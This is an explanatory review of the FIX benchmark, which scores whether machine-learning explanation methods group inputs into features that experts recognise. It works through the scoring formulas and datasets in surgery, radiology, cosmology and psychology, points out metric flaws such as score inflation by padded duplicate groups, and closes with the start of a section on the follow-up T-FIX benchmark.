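# The FIX benchmark: measuring whether AI explanations use the features that experts use

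## What the FIX benchmark measures and why it was built

FIX, short for Features Interpretable to eXperts, is a benchmark for methods that explain the output of machine-learning models. Many such methods begin by dividing an image, a text or a time series into pieces. FIX measures how closely those pieces match the ones a specialist would pick out, such as the organs in a surgical image or the words of apology in a message. Eric Wong of the University of Pennsylvania and twelve co-authors released the paper as a preprint in September 2024 and submitted it to the *Journal of Data-centric Machine Learning Research* that December. The journal published it on 16 June 2025.

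Wong is an assistant professor of computer science. He works on understanding, debugging and guaranteeing the behaviour of models that learn from data, according to Schmidt Sciences' fellowship profile *Eric Wong*. Five of his co-authors are joint lead authors: Helen Jin, Shreya Havaldar, Chaehyeon Kim, Anton Xue and Weiqiu You. The others include four members of Penn's physics and astronomy department and two surgeons.

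### Why experts stayed away

The most familiar way to explain a prediction is feature attribution, which scores each input feature by its importance to that prediction. If the inputs are a patient's age and blood pressure, a doctor can read the scores directly. If the input is an image, its low-level features, the smallest units of the input, are pixels, and a doctor can do little with a score for one pixel among a million. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2025) write in *The FIX Benchmark* that attribution scores are only as interpretable as the features underneath them. On their blog, DebugML, they add that single pixels and single words may mean too little even for experts to understand, and that experts in different fields care about different features.

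Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues had made a similar complaint in *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning* (2022). They argued that heatmaps, which colour an image by importance, do little for users who don't know deep learning. They wanted explanations like the ones experts give one another, their apprentices and novices.

Wong said that his doctoral work dealt only with theoretical benchmarks, but that he now worked with doctors and cosmologists on questions he would never have come across alone (Pappas, 2023, *Penn Engineering's ASSET Center*). In a seminar in autumn 2023, he complained that it was unclear what many explanations mean, let alone how anyone could use them (Wong, 2023, *The Road to Explainable AI v2.0*).

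Wong gave the fullest version of this diagnosis in July 2025, at the Actionable Interpretability workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The organisers conceded in their description of the workshop that insights into how AI systems work internally had rarely influenced how people build them. In *Explanations for Experts via Guarantees and Domain Knowledge*, Wong asked why domain experts had "largely stayed away" after years of research on interpreting models. He argued that a major obstacle is translating explanations into terms experts can use. The exact meaning of an explanation is often unclear, so experts don't know what to do with it, and it doesn't match the way they think. He proposed a line of work for each problem. Explanations with certified guarantees would have a mathematically precise meaning, and benchmarks of agreement with expert knowledge would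 show whether an explanation makes sense in the expert's own terms. FIX, then ten months old, is such a benchmark.

Wong's abstract has no figures on how many experts stay away, and it doesn't specify what they stay away from. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues independently support the observation in *Position*, where they argue that explanations rarely influence real-world workflows and that people often generate them and then discard them. But they give a different cause, which is that researchers have not worked out how to fit explanations into whole systems that include people. Someone who attended Wong's talk offers a third diagnosis in *Is interpretability for control or for science* (2025). The attendee recalls that Wong presented work with two experts in astronomy and three in healthcare, and concludes that a lack of such collaborators holds the field back. If that is right, a benchmark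 can still help, because it stores some of the collaborators' knowledge in a form that other researchers can use without recruiting experts themselves.

### Expert features

FIX evaluates groups, which are sets of low-level features treated as a single thing, such as all the pixels of an organ. An expert feature is a group that specialists in the field find meaningful for the task. Specialists usually have a sense of what their expert features are, but defining them formally is hard, and marking them by hand on thousands of images is slow and expensive. Jin and colleagues therefore ask whether a computer can measure how well a proposed group agrees with expert knowledge. They hope other researchers will then invent methods that find good groups automatically.

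The FIX team's guiding principle is that experts should design expert features for experts, and the team set three conditions for the benchmark. First, specialists must develop both the features and the way of scoring them, in a form that their field widely accepts. Second, in each task, specialists must reason with expert features by default while models work from low-level ones, because that mismatch is the barrier the team wants to remove. Third, the tasks must span several kinds of data and learning problems, so that a method tailored to one of them can't do well overall.

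Outsiders cannot easily tell how much specialists shaped each score. The team reports working directly with experts in every setting, and the surgeons and astronomers are listed as authors. No author lists an affiliation with a radiology or psychology department, although the benchmark covers both fields. The team may have consulted experts in those fields without making them authors, and in psychology it could also use published theory.

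The six datasets are chest X-rays, video stills from gallbladder operations, maps of matter in simulated universes, simulated brightness records of supernovae and other astronomical objects, politeness-rated conversations between Wikipedia editors in four languages, and Reddit comments labelled by emotion.

Earlier benchmarks for explanations mostly test other properties. Quantus and OpenXAI, for instance, cover faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its answer. Jin and colleagues also note a shortage of tests close to real use, citing a review that found only four of more than 50 language datasets suitable for evaluating explanations with human users and realistic tasks. FIX takes its tasks from real fields and checks whether an explanation consists of pieces the user recognises. This is probably a precondition for explanations to improve users'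 decisions, but FIX does not test whether they do.

### From one group to a score

An input x has d low-level features. For an image of 100 pixels, d is 100. A group is a binary mask of length d, with a one for each feature in the group and a zero for every other feature. A method under test returns a set G of masks, which may overlap and need not cover the whole input.

FIX first scores each group of features separately, using a function called ExpertAlign. The function takes the group's mask g and the input x and returns a number from 0 to 1 for how well the group agrees with expert knowledge. Each dataset has its own version of ExpertAlign, and these versions together contain all the specialist knowledge in the benchmark.

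The next step moves from groups to low-level features. For the feature numbered i, collect every group in G that contains it and average their ExpertAlign scores. Jin and colleagues call the result FeatureAlign(i). A feature that no group contains gets 0. The benchmark's overall score, FIXScore, is the average over all d features:

FIXScore(G, x) = (FeatureAlign(1) + FeatureAlign(2) + … + FeatureAlign(d)) / d

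FIXScore is calculated pixel by pixel, although averaging over the groups would be simpler, because a group average would give full marks to a method that returned one flawless group and ignored the rest of the input. The score depends only on the groups and the input, not on the model whose prediction needs explaining, so a high score is not evidence that the model used those groups. *T-FIX* (2025), a paper from the same research group that extends the idea to explanations written by language models, restates the formula unchanged and notes that FIX covers only explanations made of feature groups.

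ExpertAlign comes in two kinds. Explicit alignment is possible where labelled expert features exist, as they do for the surgical images and the X-rays. The function compares the proposed group g with every labelled expert feature e and keeps the best match:

ExpertAlign(g, x) = the largest value, over all e, of |g ∩ e| / |g ∪ e|

The fraction is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. Suppose an organ fills 40 pixels, and a proposed group contains 30 of them plus 10 pixels outside the organ. The overlap is 30 pixels and the combined area is 50, so the IoU is 0.6. A group scores lower if it misses part of the organ or extends beyond it.

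The other four datasets have no such labels, so the team uses implicit alignment, in which a formula designed with experts scores the group directly. For the Wikipedia conversations, the formula measures how close a group of words is to known categories of polite and rude language. A formula can score another ten thousand inputs without more work from specialists, who would otherwise have to label each one. However, someone has to reduce the expertise to an equation, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the implicit features "are by no means comprehensive".

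For the explicit case, they also state a theorem that the labelled expert features themselves receive a FIXScore of exactly 1 if they have full coverage, meaning that every low-level feature belongs to at least one of them. This follows because each labelled feature matches itself with an IoU of 1, so with full coverage the score is an average of ones.

The condition of full coverage matters a good deal. Picture a 100-pixel image with one labelled organ of 40 pixels. A method that outlines the organ perfectly, and proposes nothing else, earns 1 for each of the organ's 40 pixels and 0 for each of the 60 pixels it leaves uncovered, so its FIXScore is 0.4. If the experts have labelled the background too, and the method also finds that, the score is 1. The same arithmetic gives the scores for a few other answers:

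| Groups the method proposes | What the experts labelled | FIXScore |
|---|---|---|
| Organ | Organ | 0.40 |
| Organ and background | Organ | 0.40 |
| Whole image as one group | Organ | 0.40 |
| Organ, plus the whole image | Organ | 0.52 |
| Whole image as one group | Organ and background | 0.60 |
| Organ and background | Organ and background | 1.00 |

When only the organ has a label, a perfect outline scores no better than a single group covering the whole picture. That group has an IoU of 40/100 with the organ, and all 100 pixels inherit that 0.4. Any single group that contains the whole organ also scores 0.4, because a looser group has a lower IoU but applies it to proportionally more pixels. Proposing both the outline and the whole picture scores higher, at 0.52. So when the labels don't cover the whole picture, the experts' own answer can score below the best available. Averaging over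 the labelled pixels alone would give the perfect outline 1 and the whole picture 0.4, but a method could then propose arbitrary groups in the rest of the picture without lowering its score.

Jin and colleagues claim two strengths for their average of averages. Repeating a group cannot raise a score that is already perfect, and adding an expert feature that overlaps with none of the existing groups always improves the score. Both claims are correct, though the first is modest because no score can exceed 1. On DebugML, the team also claims that the design prevents near-duplicate groups from inflating the score, which is too strong. If the method that scored 0.52 with the organ and the whole image adds a second organ mask that misses a single pixel, its score rises to about 0.56, because good masks now outnumber the bad one in the average for nearly every organ pixel. Near-copies are harmless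 only where groups don't overlap; elsewhere, a method can raise its score by repeating its best guess.

### What the team tested

The team intends FIX for evaluation only and wants entrants to leave FIXScore out of their training. They can instead take models that have learned the ordinary task, such as detecting disease in an X-ray, and look for groups inside those; the team supplies such models with the benchmark. For its own first results it ran thirteen existing ways of forming groups:

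| Method | Data | How it forms groups |
|---|---|---|
| Whole input ("Identity" in the paper) | All | Puts the entire input into one group |
| Random groups | All | Picks low-level features at random, with a cap on the number of groups |
| Patches | Images | Cuts the image into a grid of equal cells |
| Quickshift | Images | Joins neighbouring pixels that look alike |
| Watershed | Images | Treats the image as a landscape and simulates flooding to find its basins |
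| SAM | Images | Uses Meta's Segment Anything Model, a trained network that outlines objects |
| CRAFT | Images | Finds recurring concepts inside a trained network and maps where each appears |
| Time slices | Time series | Cuts the series into slices of equal length (5, 10 or 15) |
| Words | Text | Makes each word its own group |
| Phrases | Text | Splits the text at punctuation |
| Sentences | Text | Makes each sentence a group |
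| Clustering | All | On images, merges Quickshift segments that a trained network represents similarly |
| Archipelago | All | On images, joins Quickshift segments that interact in their effect on a trained network |

Jin and colleagues' tests do not support the broad conclusion in their abstract that "popular feature-based explanation methods have poor alignment with expert-specified knowledge". Most of the entries in the table only divide an input into parts, such as a grid of squares or a list of sentences. They don't assign importance to those parts, so they aren't explanations. Only CRAFT and Archipelago come from research on attribution. The table omits LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, the attribution methods cited at the start of the paper. Later in the paper, the team describes the result more narrowly, as a finding about common techniques for extracting higher-level features,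 and that wording fits what they did.

The broader claim still has some merit. An attribution method has to score some set of units, and the methods in the table are common ways of producing them. LIME, for example, usually scores Quickshift segments when it explains an image. If the segments cut across organs, careful scoring won't fix them. But this is an argument about what would probably happen to attribution methods, and the team did not run an experiment to test it.

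FIXScore also provides no common standard for calling a result "poor". Every dataset has its own ExpertAlign, so the same number can mean different things on different datasets. The whole-input method, which treats the entire input as one group, scores about 0.015 on the supernova data and about 0.61 on the politeness data, but this does not mean it captures what psychologists know forty times better than what astronomers know. The surgical images and the X-rays share the IoU formula, but their labels cover different proportions of each picture, and the 100-pixel example shows how much that alone can change a score. The team also did not include a human specialist among its thirteen methods, which would have shown what a good score looks like in practice. A FIXScore of 0.3 is therefore informative only when compared with other methods' scores on the same dataset, with the whole-input and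 random groups as the baselines to beat.

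## Medical images: matching organs and anatomy

FIX scores two of its six datasets, the stills from gallbladder operations and the chest X-rays, by their overlap (IoU) with labelled expert features.

### Gallbladder surgery

Surgeons in the United States perform more than 750,000 keyhole gallbladder removals a year. They work from a camera image, and a common complication is injury to the bile duct. Jin and colleagues cite an eightfold increase in mortality after these injuries and a cost to US healthcare of more than $1 billion a year. They also attribute 97% of the injuries to surgeons misperceiving the anatomy, which is often hidden by inflammation and obstructing tissue.

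A model that marks safe and dangerous areas on the screen could help. But according to Jin and colleagues, experienced surgeons rarely trust opaque output, and inexperienced ones may trust it too much. The team therefore wants explanations to follow an existing surgical habit. Before any irreversible step, surgeons commonly establish the "critical view of safety", a view of the vital structures clear enough for them to see where they can cut. The benchmark's project page, *FIX*, also calls for explanations based on the anatomy surgeons use to judge safety.

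The dataset has 1,015 frames from 118 videos. A model has to mark each pixel as safe, unsafe or background. The expert features are surgeons' outlines of the liver, the gallbladder and the hepatocystic triangle, a small area bordered by the liver and two bile ducts. These outlines come from a 2022 study by Amin Madani, Daniel Hashimoto and others. Those two are also the two surgeons on the FIX team, so the dataset fits the team's motto of features by experts, for experts well.

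In the preprint, Jin and colleagues split the frames at random into 812 for training and 203 for testing. In the journal version, they split them by video, into 785 and 230. Splitting by video is better because two frames from one operation can look nearly identical.

The labels are less detailed than the surgical check they are based on. To establish the critical view, a surgeon must see that only two structures, the cystic duct and the cystic artery, enter the gallbladder. FIX labels neither, so a method could match every organ and still fail to distinguish the duct that the surgeon should cut from the one they must spare. *Endoscapes2023* (Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues, 2024) presents a collection of 201 gallbladder videos in which three trained surgeons assessed the critical view itself.

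### Chest X-rays

The X-ray dataset is much larger, with 28,868 images. The task is to detect 14 pathologies, such as pneumonia, an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. The expert features are 14 anatomical structures, including the lungs, collarbones, shoulder blades, heart, aorta and spine. Jin and colleagues chose them because radiologists' reports commonly refer to anatomy. They hope that explanations in these terms will help radiologists decide when to trust a model, since inaccurate AI assistance can make their own diagnoses worse.

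A pretrained segmentation model from TorchXRayVision, a software library for chest X-rays, outlined these 14 structures, because the team could not find a dataset with both pathology labels and anatomical outlines. The paper describes no check of the outlines by radiologists. An X-ray score therefore measures agreement with another neural network's outlines. These may be good enough for something as large and distinct as a lung. But where the network draws an edge in the wrong place, a method scores higher by repeating the error than by drawing the edge correctly.

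Whole structures may also be the wrong target. A radiologist who reports a nodule will name the lung it is in, but will also point to the nodule. If a method perfectly outlines a nodule that fills a twentieth of the lung, the outline's IoU with the lung is 0.05. The method therefore scores worse than one that outlines the whole lung without showing where the nodule is.

### The scores

Jin and colleagues ran nine methods on both datasets:

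| Method | Surgery | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Whole input | 0.4648 | 0.2154 |
| SAM | 0.3642 | 0.3151 |
| Archipelago | 0.3271 | 0.2148 |
| Clustering | 0.2839 | 0.2627 |
| Watershed | 0.2806 | 0.1452 |
| Quickshift | 0.2664 | 0.3419 |
| Random groups | 0.1084 | 0.0427 |
| Patches | 0.0327 | 0.0999 |
| CRAFT | 0.0278 | 0.1175 |

On the surgical images, the trivial method of using the whole input scores highest, 0.10 above SAM, the next best. On the X-rays, Quickshift, SAM and clustering beat the whole input, and Archipelago ties with it. The whole-input score on the surgical images is the most surprising number in the table, but Jin and colleagues do not discuss it in their commentary on the scores.

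The FIX paper's commentary also contradicts its results table. It says that Quickshift does better than patches and Watershed on both medical datasets because these are natural images. That ranking holds for the X-rays, but on surgery Watershed scores 0.2806 and Quickshift 0.2664, a gap nearly three times the larger of the two standard deviations. The preprint has the same sentence above scores of 0.2807 for Watershed and 0.2622 for Quickshift, so the mismatch did not come from late revisions. The scores are a better guide than the commentary, and they do not support a general preference for Quickshift on medical images.

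Clustering and Archipelago join Quickshift segments into larger groups. On the surgery images, this raises the score from 0.27 to 0.28 with clustering and 0.33 with Archipelago. On the X-rays, it lowers the score from 0.34 to 0.26 with clustering and 0.21 with Archipelago. The likely reason is the size of the labelled structures, which explains much of the table.

### Why the whole picture wins on surgery

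The explanation that follows is a calculation from the published formula. Jin and colleagues do not report it.

The IoU of the whole image with a labelled structure equals the share of the image that the structure fills. ExpertAlign keeps the best match, so the whole-input score equals the share filled by the largest labelled structure. That share averages 46% in surgical frames and 22% in X-rays. The surgical score of 0.4648 can therefore be calculated from the labels alone, without running a method.

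Small groups, by contrast, can score low even when none of them crosses an organ's edge. In the 100-pixel image with one organ of 40 pixels, the whole picture and a perfect outline of the organ both score 0.4. If the image is instead cut into fifty 2-pixel patches, with none crossing the organ's edge, twenty of them together make up the organ exactly. Each of those twenty has an IoU of only 2/40, or 0.05, so the FIXScore is 0.02, a twentieth of the whole picture's score. More generally, if no grid cell crosses a structure's edge and the structures don't overlap, the score is one cell's share of the image times the number of structures. This may partly explain why patches score three times as high on the X-rays, which have 14 structures, as on surgery.

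Scoring fragments low is defensible because surgeons think of the liver as one thing, but an outline of the entire screen is even less useful to them.

A fairly good segmentation can also score lower than a single group covering the whole picture. Suppose a method selects a 40-pixel region that contains 30 of the organ's pixels, for an IoU of 0.6, and puts the remaining pixels into a second group. If only the organ has a label, the second group has an IoU of 0.11 and the FIXScore is 0.31, compared with 0.4 for the whole picture.

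So it matters a great deal whether the background counts as an expert feature in the surgical data, but the published descriptions are unclear. The main text of the paper names the three organs as the expert labels, while an appendix lists background as a fourth. The released label files give every pixel a value, but background is 0, which programmers often use to mean "nothing here".

If background doesn't count, even the surgeons' outlines score only the fraction of the frame that the organs fill together. That fraction averages at least 0.46 and may not be much higher, in which case SAM's 0.36 is respectable. If background does count, the surgeons' outlines score 1 and SAM's score is far below that. Jin and colleagues could show which is true by scoring the surgeons' labels with their formula and reporting the result with the other scores.

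### Padding the groups

Incomplete labels also allow a method to raise its score by making its groups worse. For example, a method could output six copies of the perfect outline of the 40-pixel organ, with a different ten background pixels added to each, so that the copies together cover the whole image. Each group then has 50 pixels and an IoU of 40/50. Every pixel belongs only to groups that score 0.8, so the FIXScore is 0.8, double that of the clean outline. With sixty copies and one background pixel added to each, the score rises to 0.98.

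A method can do this without the right answer, just by making several copies of its best guess and spreading the leftover pixels among them. The next table compares the results, first with only the organ labelled and then with the background labelled too. The "rough guess" is the region with an IoU of 0.6.

| Groups the method proposes | Organ labelled | Organ and background labelled |
|---|---|---|
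| Fifty 2-pixel patches | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Rough guess, and the rest as a second group | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Whole picture | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Rough guess, padded into six groups | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Perfect outline, padded into six groups | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Perfect outline, and the rest as a second group | 0.40 | 1.00 |

With only the organ labelled, the padded rough guess beats the perfect outline.

Padding undermines both strengths that Jin and colleagues claim for their average: resistance to duplicates and a reward for diversity. The six padded groups are near-duplicates, sharing 40 of their 50 pixels, yet they double the score. The formula rewards covering new expert features, but it also rewards covering pixels that belong to no expert feature, as long as their group matches one well. When the background has no label, its pixels score 0 in a separate group but 0.8 each when spread across copies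 of the organ.

None of the nine methods appears to have been designed to exploit this, and the results table is not evidence that any of them did. The risk is that future methods will. Even a researcher who never trains on FIXScore can unintentionally move towards padded groups by trying several settings and keeping the one that scores best.

### What would repair the score

Labelling every pixel would help most. With the background labelled, the perfect answer scores highest, and the rough, unpadded segmentation scores higher than both its padded version and the whole image. Padding can still raise the score of a method that finds the organ but can't group the remaining pixels, because the method can spread those pixels over copies, but it can no longer raise that score above a correct answer's.

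A cap on the number of groups would only partly help. Jin and colleagues already cap their random baseline at roughly one and a half times the number of expert features, which means two groups for a single labelled organ. Two copies of the perfect outline, each padded with 30 background pixels, score 0.57, which is less than 0.8 but still more than the clean outline's 0.4. A cap therefore works best alongside full coverage.

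A stricter option for surgery is to forbid overlapping groups. Each pixel in the surgical labels belongs to only one class, so a correct answer never needs overlap, and this would stop anyone from submitting copies of the same organ. The rule would not suit the X-rays, where the shadow of a collarbone can fall across a lung and the same pixel properly belongs to both.

All of these repairs still give large structures more weight than small ones, because FIXScore is an average over pixels. If the hepatocystic triangle fills 5% of a frame, a method that outlines everything except the triangle perfectly loses only 0.05, even though surgeons most need to know what they are looking at in that small area. *Strategies to Improve Real-World Applicability of Laparoscopic Anatomy Segmentation Models* raises a related concern. It examines how differences in organ size affect eight common metrics and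 warns that a poorly chosen metric can skew a model's apparent performance. Publishing a separate score for each organ would show whether a method finds the triangle at all.

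## Cosmology and psychology: expert knowledge written as a formula

In the other four datasets, a formula designed with experts scores each group. These datasets have no labelled expert features to compare against, so the formula can measure little more than whether the members of a group belong together. A fragment of an expert feature can therefore score as well as the whole feature, which explains many of the results.

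The limits and proofs in this section are calculations from the printed formulas. Jin and colleagues do not report them.

### Maps of matter

A mass map shows the distribution of matter across a patch of sky. Cosmologists want to use such maps to infer two numbers about the early universe: Ω_m, matter's share of the total energy density, and σ_8, which describes how much the density of matter fluctuates. Nobody knows how to measure either directly. Neural networks can learn to predict them from simulations, but the predictions alone give cosmologists little insight. The project page, *FIX*, suggests that explanations in terms of known cosmic structures could draw attention to new patterns. The dataset has 110,000 simulated maps of 66 by 66 pixels.

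The expert features are voids, which are large regions with less matter than average, and clusters, which are small, very dense spots. A pixel counts as void if its value is below 0, and as cluster if its value is more than three times the map's standard deviation. Everything in between is neither. The score for a group is

ExpertAlign(g, x) = Purity(g, x) × Ratio(g, x)

Ratio is the share of the group's pixels that are void or cluster. Purity looks only at those pixels and measures how far they are all of one kind. If v and c are the void and cluster shares among them, so that v + c = 1, then

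Purity = (2 + v log₂ v + c log₂ c) / 2

Jin and colleagues show a group proposed by Quickshift that is 71.0% void and 0.8% cluster. Its Ratio is 0.719. Of the pixels that are either void or cluster, 98.8% are void and 1.2% are cluster, which gives a Purity of 0.954. Multiplying the Ratio by the Purity gives 0.686, the same as the published score.

However, the paper wrongly says that Purity is 0 for an even mix of void and cluster. With v and c both at one half, the formula gives 0.5. A version that did fall to 0 would give the Quickshift group a score of 0.653, so the team evidently used the formula as printed, under which an evenly mixed group loses only half its score.

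Eight of the nine methods score between 0.548 (the whole-input baseline) and 0.559 (Watershed), with random groups at 0.551. The ninth, CRAFT, scores 0.400. Jin and colleagues suggest that the range is unusual because mass maps look more like topographic surfaces than natural images, and because voids and clusters don't cover the whole map. The second reason is close to the correct explanation.

Suppose the groups don't overlap. A group's Ratio multiplied by its size is simply the number of void and cluster pixels in it, so

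FIXScore = (sum over groups of Purity × number of void and cluster pixels) / d

Because Purity is at most 1, the score cannot exceed the share of void and cluster pixels in the map, however good the grouping. A method that covers the whole map without overlaps also cannot score below the whole-input baseline, because dividing a group never makes its parts more mixed on average. Clusters are so rare that the void and cluster pixels in almost any group are nearly all void, so this minimum is close to the maximum.

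An invented map of 1,000 pixels illustrates the gap. It has 575 void pixels, 10 cluster pixels and 415 that are neither. These proportions were chosen so that the whole map scores about the same as a whole map in the real data.

| Groups the method proposes | FIXScore |
|---|---|
| Whole map as one group | 0.548 |
| All void pixels, and nothing else | 0.575 |
| Void, cluster, and the rest as three groups | 0.585 |
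| Void plus all the ordinary pixels, and cluster separately | 0.585 |
| Every pixel as its own group | 0.585 |

A perfect answer scores less than 0.04 higher than no answer. It scores the same as a method that never groups pixels, although the benchmark exists because single pixels mean so little to experts. The formula ignores where pixels lie, so a few hundred dark pixels scattered across the map score the same as a connected void. The score therefore measures whether a group's pixels have the right brightness, which is weaker than the team's description on DebugML, where they say it measures how close a group is to being a structure such as a cluster or a void.

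CRAFT's score of 0.400 is below the floor, so its groups must leave gaps or overlap. Overlap also removes the ceiling, and the padding trick from the surgical images works here too. A method can push its score towards 1 by producing many copies of the void, each with a few ordinary pixels added.

### Supernovae

The supernova dataset contains about 7,800 simulated brightness records, adapted from PLAsTiCC, a 2018 public competition. The records imitate the measurements a telescope will make for the Legacy Survey of Space and Time, a large sky survey. Each record lists observation times, the colour filter used, the measured brightness and its error. The task is to tell 14 kinds of object apart, including several types of supernova. Telescope time is limited, so astronomers would like to know which time periods matter most for the classification.

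According to Jin and colleagues, astrophysicists find a stretch of the record more interpretable if the brightness in one filter follows a straight line. The formula fits a line to the measurements in each filter and keeps the best result:

ExpertAlign(g, x) = the largest value, over all filters, of p × d

Here p is the share of measurements that lie within a set multiple of their own error from the line, and d is the share of time steps that contain any data. The printed definitions of p and d don't use the group g, so read literally they would give every group in a record the same score. Presumably the code counts only the measurements inside the group.

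It is reasonable to look for straight segments, since the speed at which a supernova brightens and fades helps astronomers identify it. But calculating from the formula shows that a well-observed flat stretch, in which nothing happens, can score as high as the rise of an explosion, even though *FIX* justifies the task by the need to concentrate observations on periods of activity. Large measurement errors also raise the score, because a noisy measurement fits almost any line. And since only the best filter counts, a group can get the maximum score for a straight line in red light even if its blue measurements vary erratically.

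The whole record scores 0.015, as expected for a curve that rises and falls. Slices of length 5, 10 and 15 score 0.034, 0.056 and 0.055, and random groups score 0.036. The score rises from length 5 to 10 but not from 10 to 15, and the whole record, which is the largest possible slice, scores lowest. These results only partly support Jin and colleagues' conclusion that larger slices score higher.

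Clustering (0.262) and Archipelago (0.257) score nearly five times as high as the best slices, the clearest lead for any method on the four formula-scored datasets. For time series, the clustering method runs K-means, a standard algorithm without a neural network, on the raw values of each segment, although Jin and colleagues credit methods of this kind with the advantages of a neural approach. Clustering may do well simply because segments of similar brightness lie near a common flat line.

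These two scores were much lower when Jin and colleagues first released the preprint in 2024, at 0.130 for clustering and 0.095 for Archipelago. One has since doubled and the other has nearly tripled, and the journal version does not mention the change. Even the old scores are above that of the best slice in the journal version, so the order probably holds, but the size of the lead is less certain.

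### Politeness

Havaldar, Wong and Ungar of the FIX team had already built the politeness dataset with a fourth colleague. It has 22,800 snippets of conversation between Wikipedia editors in English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, and native speakers rated each one from −2 (very rude) to 2 (very polite). Politeness differs across these languages; in Japan, for example, it often involves acknowledging the other person's place, while Spanish speakers put more weight on mutual respect.

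The expert knowledge comes from lexicons, which are lists of words that researchers have sorted into categories such as gratitude and apology. Each language has its own. A language model converts every word into an embedding, a list of numbers that places words with similar meanings near one another. The average embedding of a category is its centre. To score a group, the formula measures the similarity of its words to each centre, averages over the words, and keeps the category that fits best:

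ExpertAlign(g, x) = the largest value, over all centres c, of the average similarity between c and the words in g

The results are in the table, next to those for the emotion dataset.

| Method | Politeness | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.6851 | 0.1182 |
| Archipelago | 0.6773 | 0.0527 |
| Clustering | 0.6680 | 0.0912 |
| Random groups | 0.6478 | 0.0303 |
| Phrases | 0.6351 | 0.0198 |
| Sentences | 0.6109 | 0.0120 |
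| Whole input | 0.6070 | 0.0103 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that individual words "appear to be the most expert-aligned features" in both datasets. For politeness, the formula guarantees this outcome among methods whose groups don't overlap.

Suppose a message contains "sorry" and "thanks". "Sorry" has a similarity of 0.9 to the apology centre and 0.5 to the gratitude centre, and "thanks" has the reverse. The two words average 0.7 as one group, whichever centre the formula uses, but score 0.9 each as separate groups.

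The general proof is just as short. Let T(g, c) be the sum of the similarities between centre c and the words in g. Because every word in g receives the group's average, the group adds the largest T(g, c) to the total for the message. Now split g into two parts, a and b. For every centre, T(g, c) = T(a, c) + T(b, c), and so

largest T(g, c) ≤ largest T(a, c) + largest T(b, c)

The split never lowers the total, because each part can then use its own best centre instead of sharing one. Sentences are pieces of the whole message, phrases are pieces of sentences, and words are pieces of phrases. This determines the order of those four methods in the table, which would be the same even with a lexicon on an unrelated subject.

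So the ranking is not evidence of what psychologists find meaningful. It is also hard to reconcile with the team's complaint that single words may be too small to interpret. A method that correctly groups "please", "accept my apology" and "next time" as one polite gesture can score no higher than single words unless it uses overlapping groups. Limiting the number of groups to 40, as the team does for its random baseline, would not help much, because the paper's example message has only 27 words.

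The formula also gives every word the same weight, so "the" counts as much as "sorry". That may be why the whole input reaches 0.607. Embeddings of ordinary words are often somewhat similar, so a long message on any topic could score well above zero. Running the formula on text unrelated to politeness would show how much of the 0.607 comes from this similarity.

### Emotion

The emotion dataset, GoEmotions, has 58,000 English Reddit comments, each labelled with one or more of 27 emotions or as neutral. Jin and colleagues want explanations to rely on emotional language rather than coincidences. The word "puppy", for instance, may appear often in joyful comments, but an angry comment can mention a puppy too.

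The psychology formula uses the circumplex model, which the psychologist James Russell published in 1980. The model arranges emotions in a circle on two axes: valence, from negative to positive, and arousal, from calm to intense. FIX finds these axes in a language model's embeddings by embedding sentences such as "I feel happy" and averaging the embeddings for five emotions at each end of each axis. It can then place any word on the same plane as the circle.

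Two quantities describe a group of words. Signal is the average distance of the words from the circle, and Relatedness is their average distance from one another. Despite the names, lower is better for both:

ExpertAlign(g, x) = tanh(exp(−Signal × Relatedness))

Tanh compresses large values and keeps the order of its inputs. Since neither distance can be negative, the exponential is at most 1 and the score is at most tanh(1), or about 0.76.

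Multiplying the two distances has odd consequences, because a group gets the top score, 0.76, if either distance is zero. "Delighted" and "miserable" could lie at opposite points on the circle and still earn that score together. Words with no emotional content do nearly as well if they are close together. A group at the centre of the circle has a Signal of 1, and with a Relatedness of 0.1 it scores 0.72. One of the four groups that Jin and colleagues give as examples of high alignment consists of "I", "someone" and "you".

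A single word has no distance from itself, so its Relatedness is 0 and every one-word group should score exactly 0.76. The words method should therefore average 0.76 over the whole dataset, and no method could score higher. It does rank first in the published results, as the formula implies, but its score there is 0.1182, which cannot have come from the formula as printed.

The 2024 preprint is even harder to reconcile with it. There, Jin and colleagues reported almost the opposite ranking, with the whole input first at 0.9602 and words last at 0.5770. Yet they called words the best features for emotion, which contradicted their table. They also left the tanh out of the formula in the main text but included it in the appendix. Six of the seven scores were above 0.76, so the team cannot have applied the tanh when calculating them. But without the tanh, each individual word should score 1,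 which doesn't match the 0.5770 reported for words.

Adding the tanh does not explain the reversal. Applied to the preprint's values, it would still give the whole input at least 0.73 and words at most 0.52, so something larger must have changed. If the scores come from the printed formula at all, the preprint's average of 0.96 for the whole input corresponds to a product of Signal and Relatedness of roughly 0.04, and the journal's average of 0.01 corresponds to a product of about 4.6. That is a hundredfold difference for the same comments with the same trivial grouping. A change in how the code places words on the plane could produce it, but this is a guess. A later revision of the preprint already has the journal's scores, but the journal version does not include any mention of the reversal, and it remains unexplained.

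Until someone explains it, the emotion scores are poor evidence for any ranking of methods. The order in the journal version is more plausible than the earlier one because it puts single words first, as the formula predicts, but the formula would put them first on any set of comments. A first check would be to run the team's scoring code on a few one-word groups and see whether "furious" and "the" both score 0.76.

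## Written explanations: T-FIX and the question of faithfulness

Large language models (LLMs) explain their answers in sentences, which FIX can't score. T-FIX, the follow-up benchmark, uses expert knowledge written in plain English instead of formulas, and another LLM scores the explanations against it.

The team released the *T-FIX* paper in November 2025, then revised it in March 2026 and again later. The paper was on the programme of NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and joint lead author Shreya Havaldar presented a poster on it at a side event of ICML in July 2026.

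T-FIX has seven tasks with 100 examples each. Five come from FIX: mass maps, supernovae, politeness, emotion and gallbladder surgery. T-FIX drops the chest X-rays and adds two tasks built from emergency-department records. In one, the model uses the first two hours of a patient's record to predict whether the patient is at high risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within 12 hours. In the other, it uses two minutes of a heart trace and some background on the patient to predict whether the heart will stop within five minutes.

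### Criteria in plain language

Each task has a list of criteria, each describing something experts look for. One of the nine sepsis criteria is that patients aged 65 or over are more susceptible to rapid sepsis and more likely to die of it.

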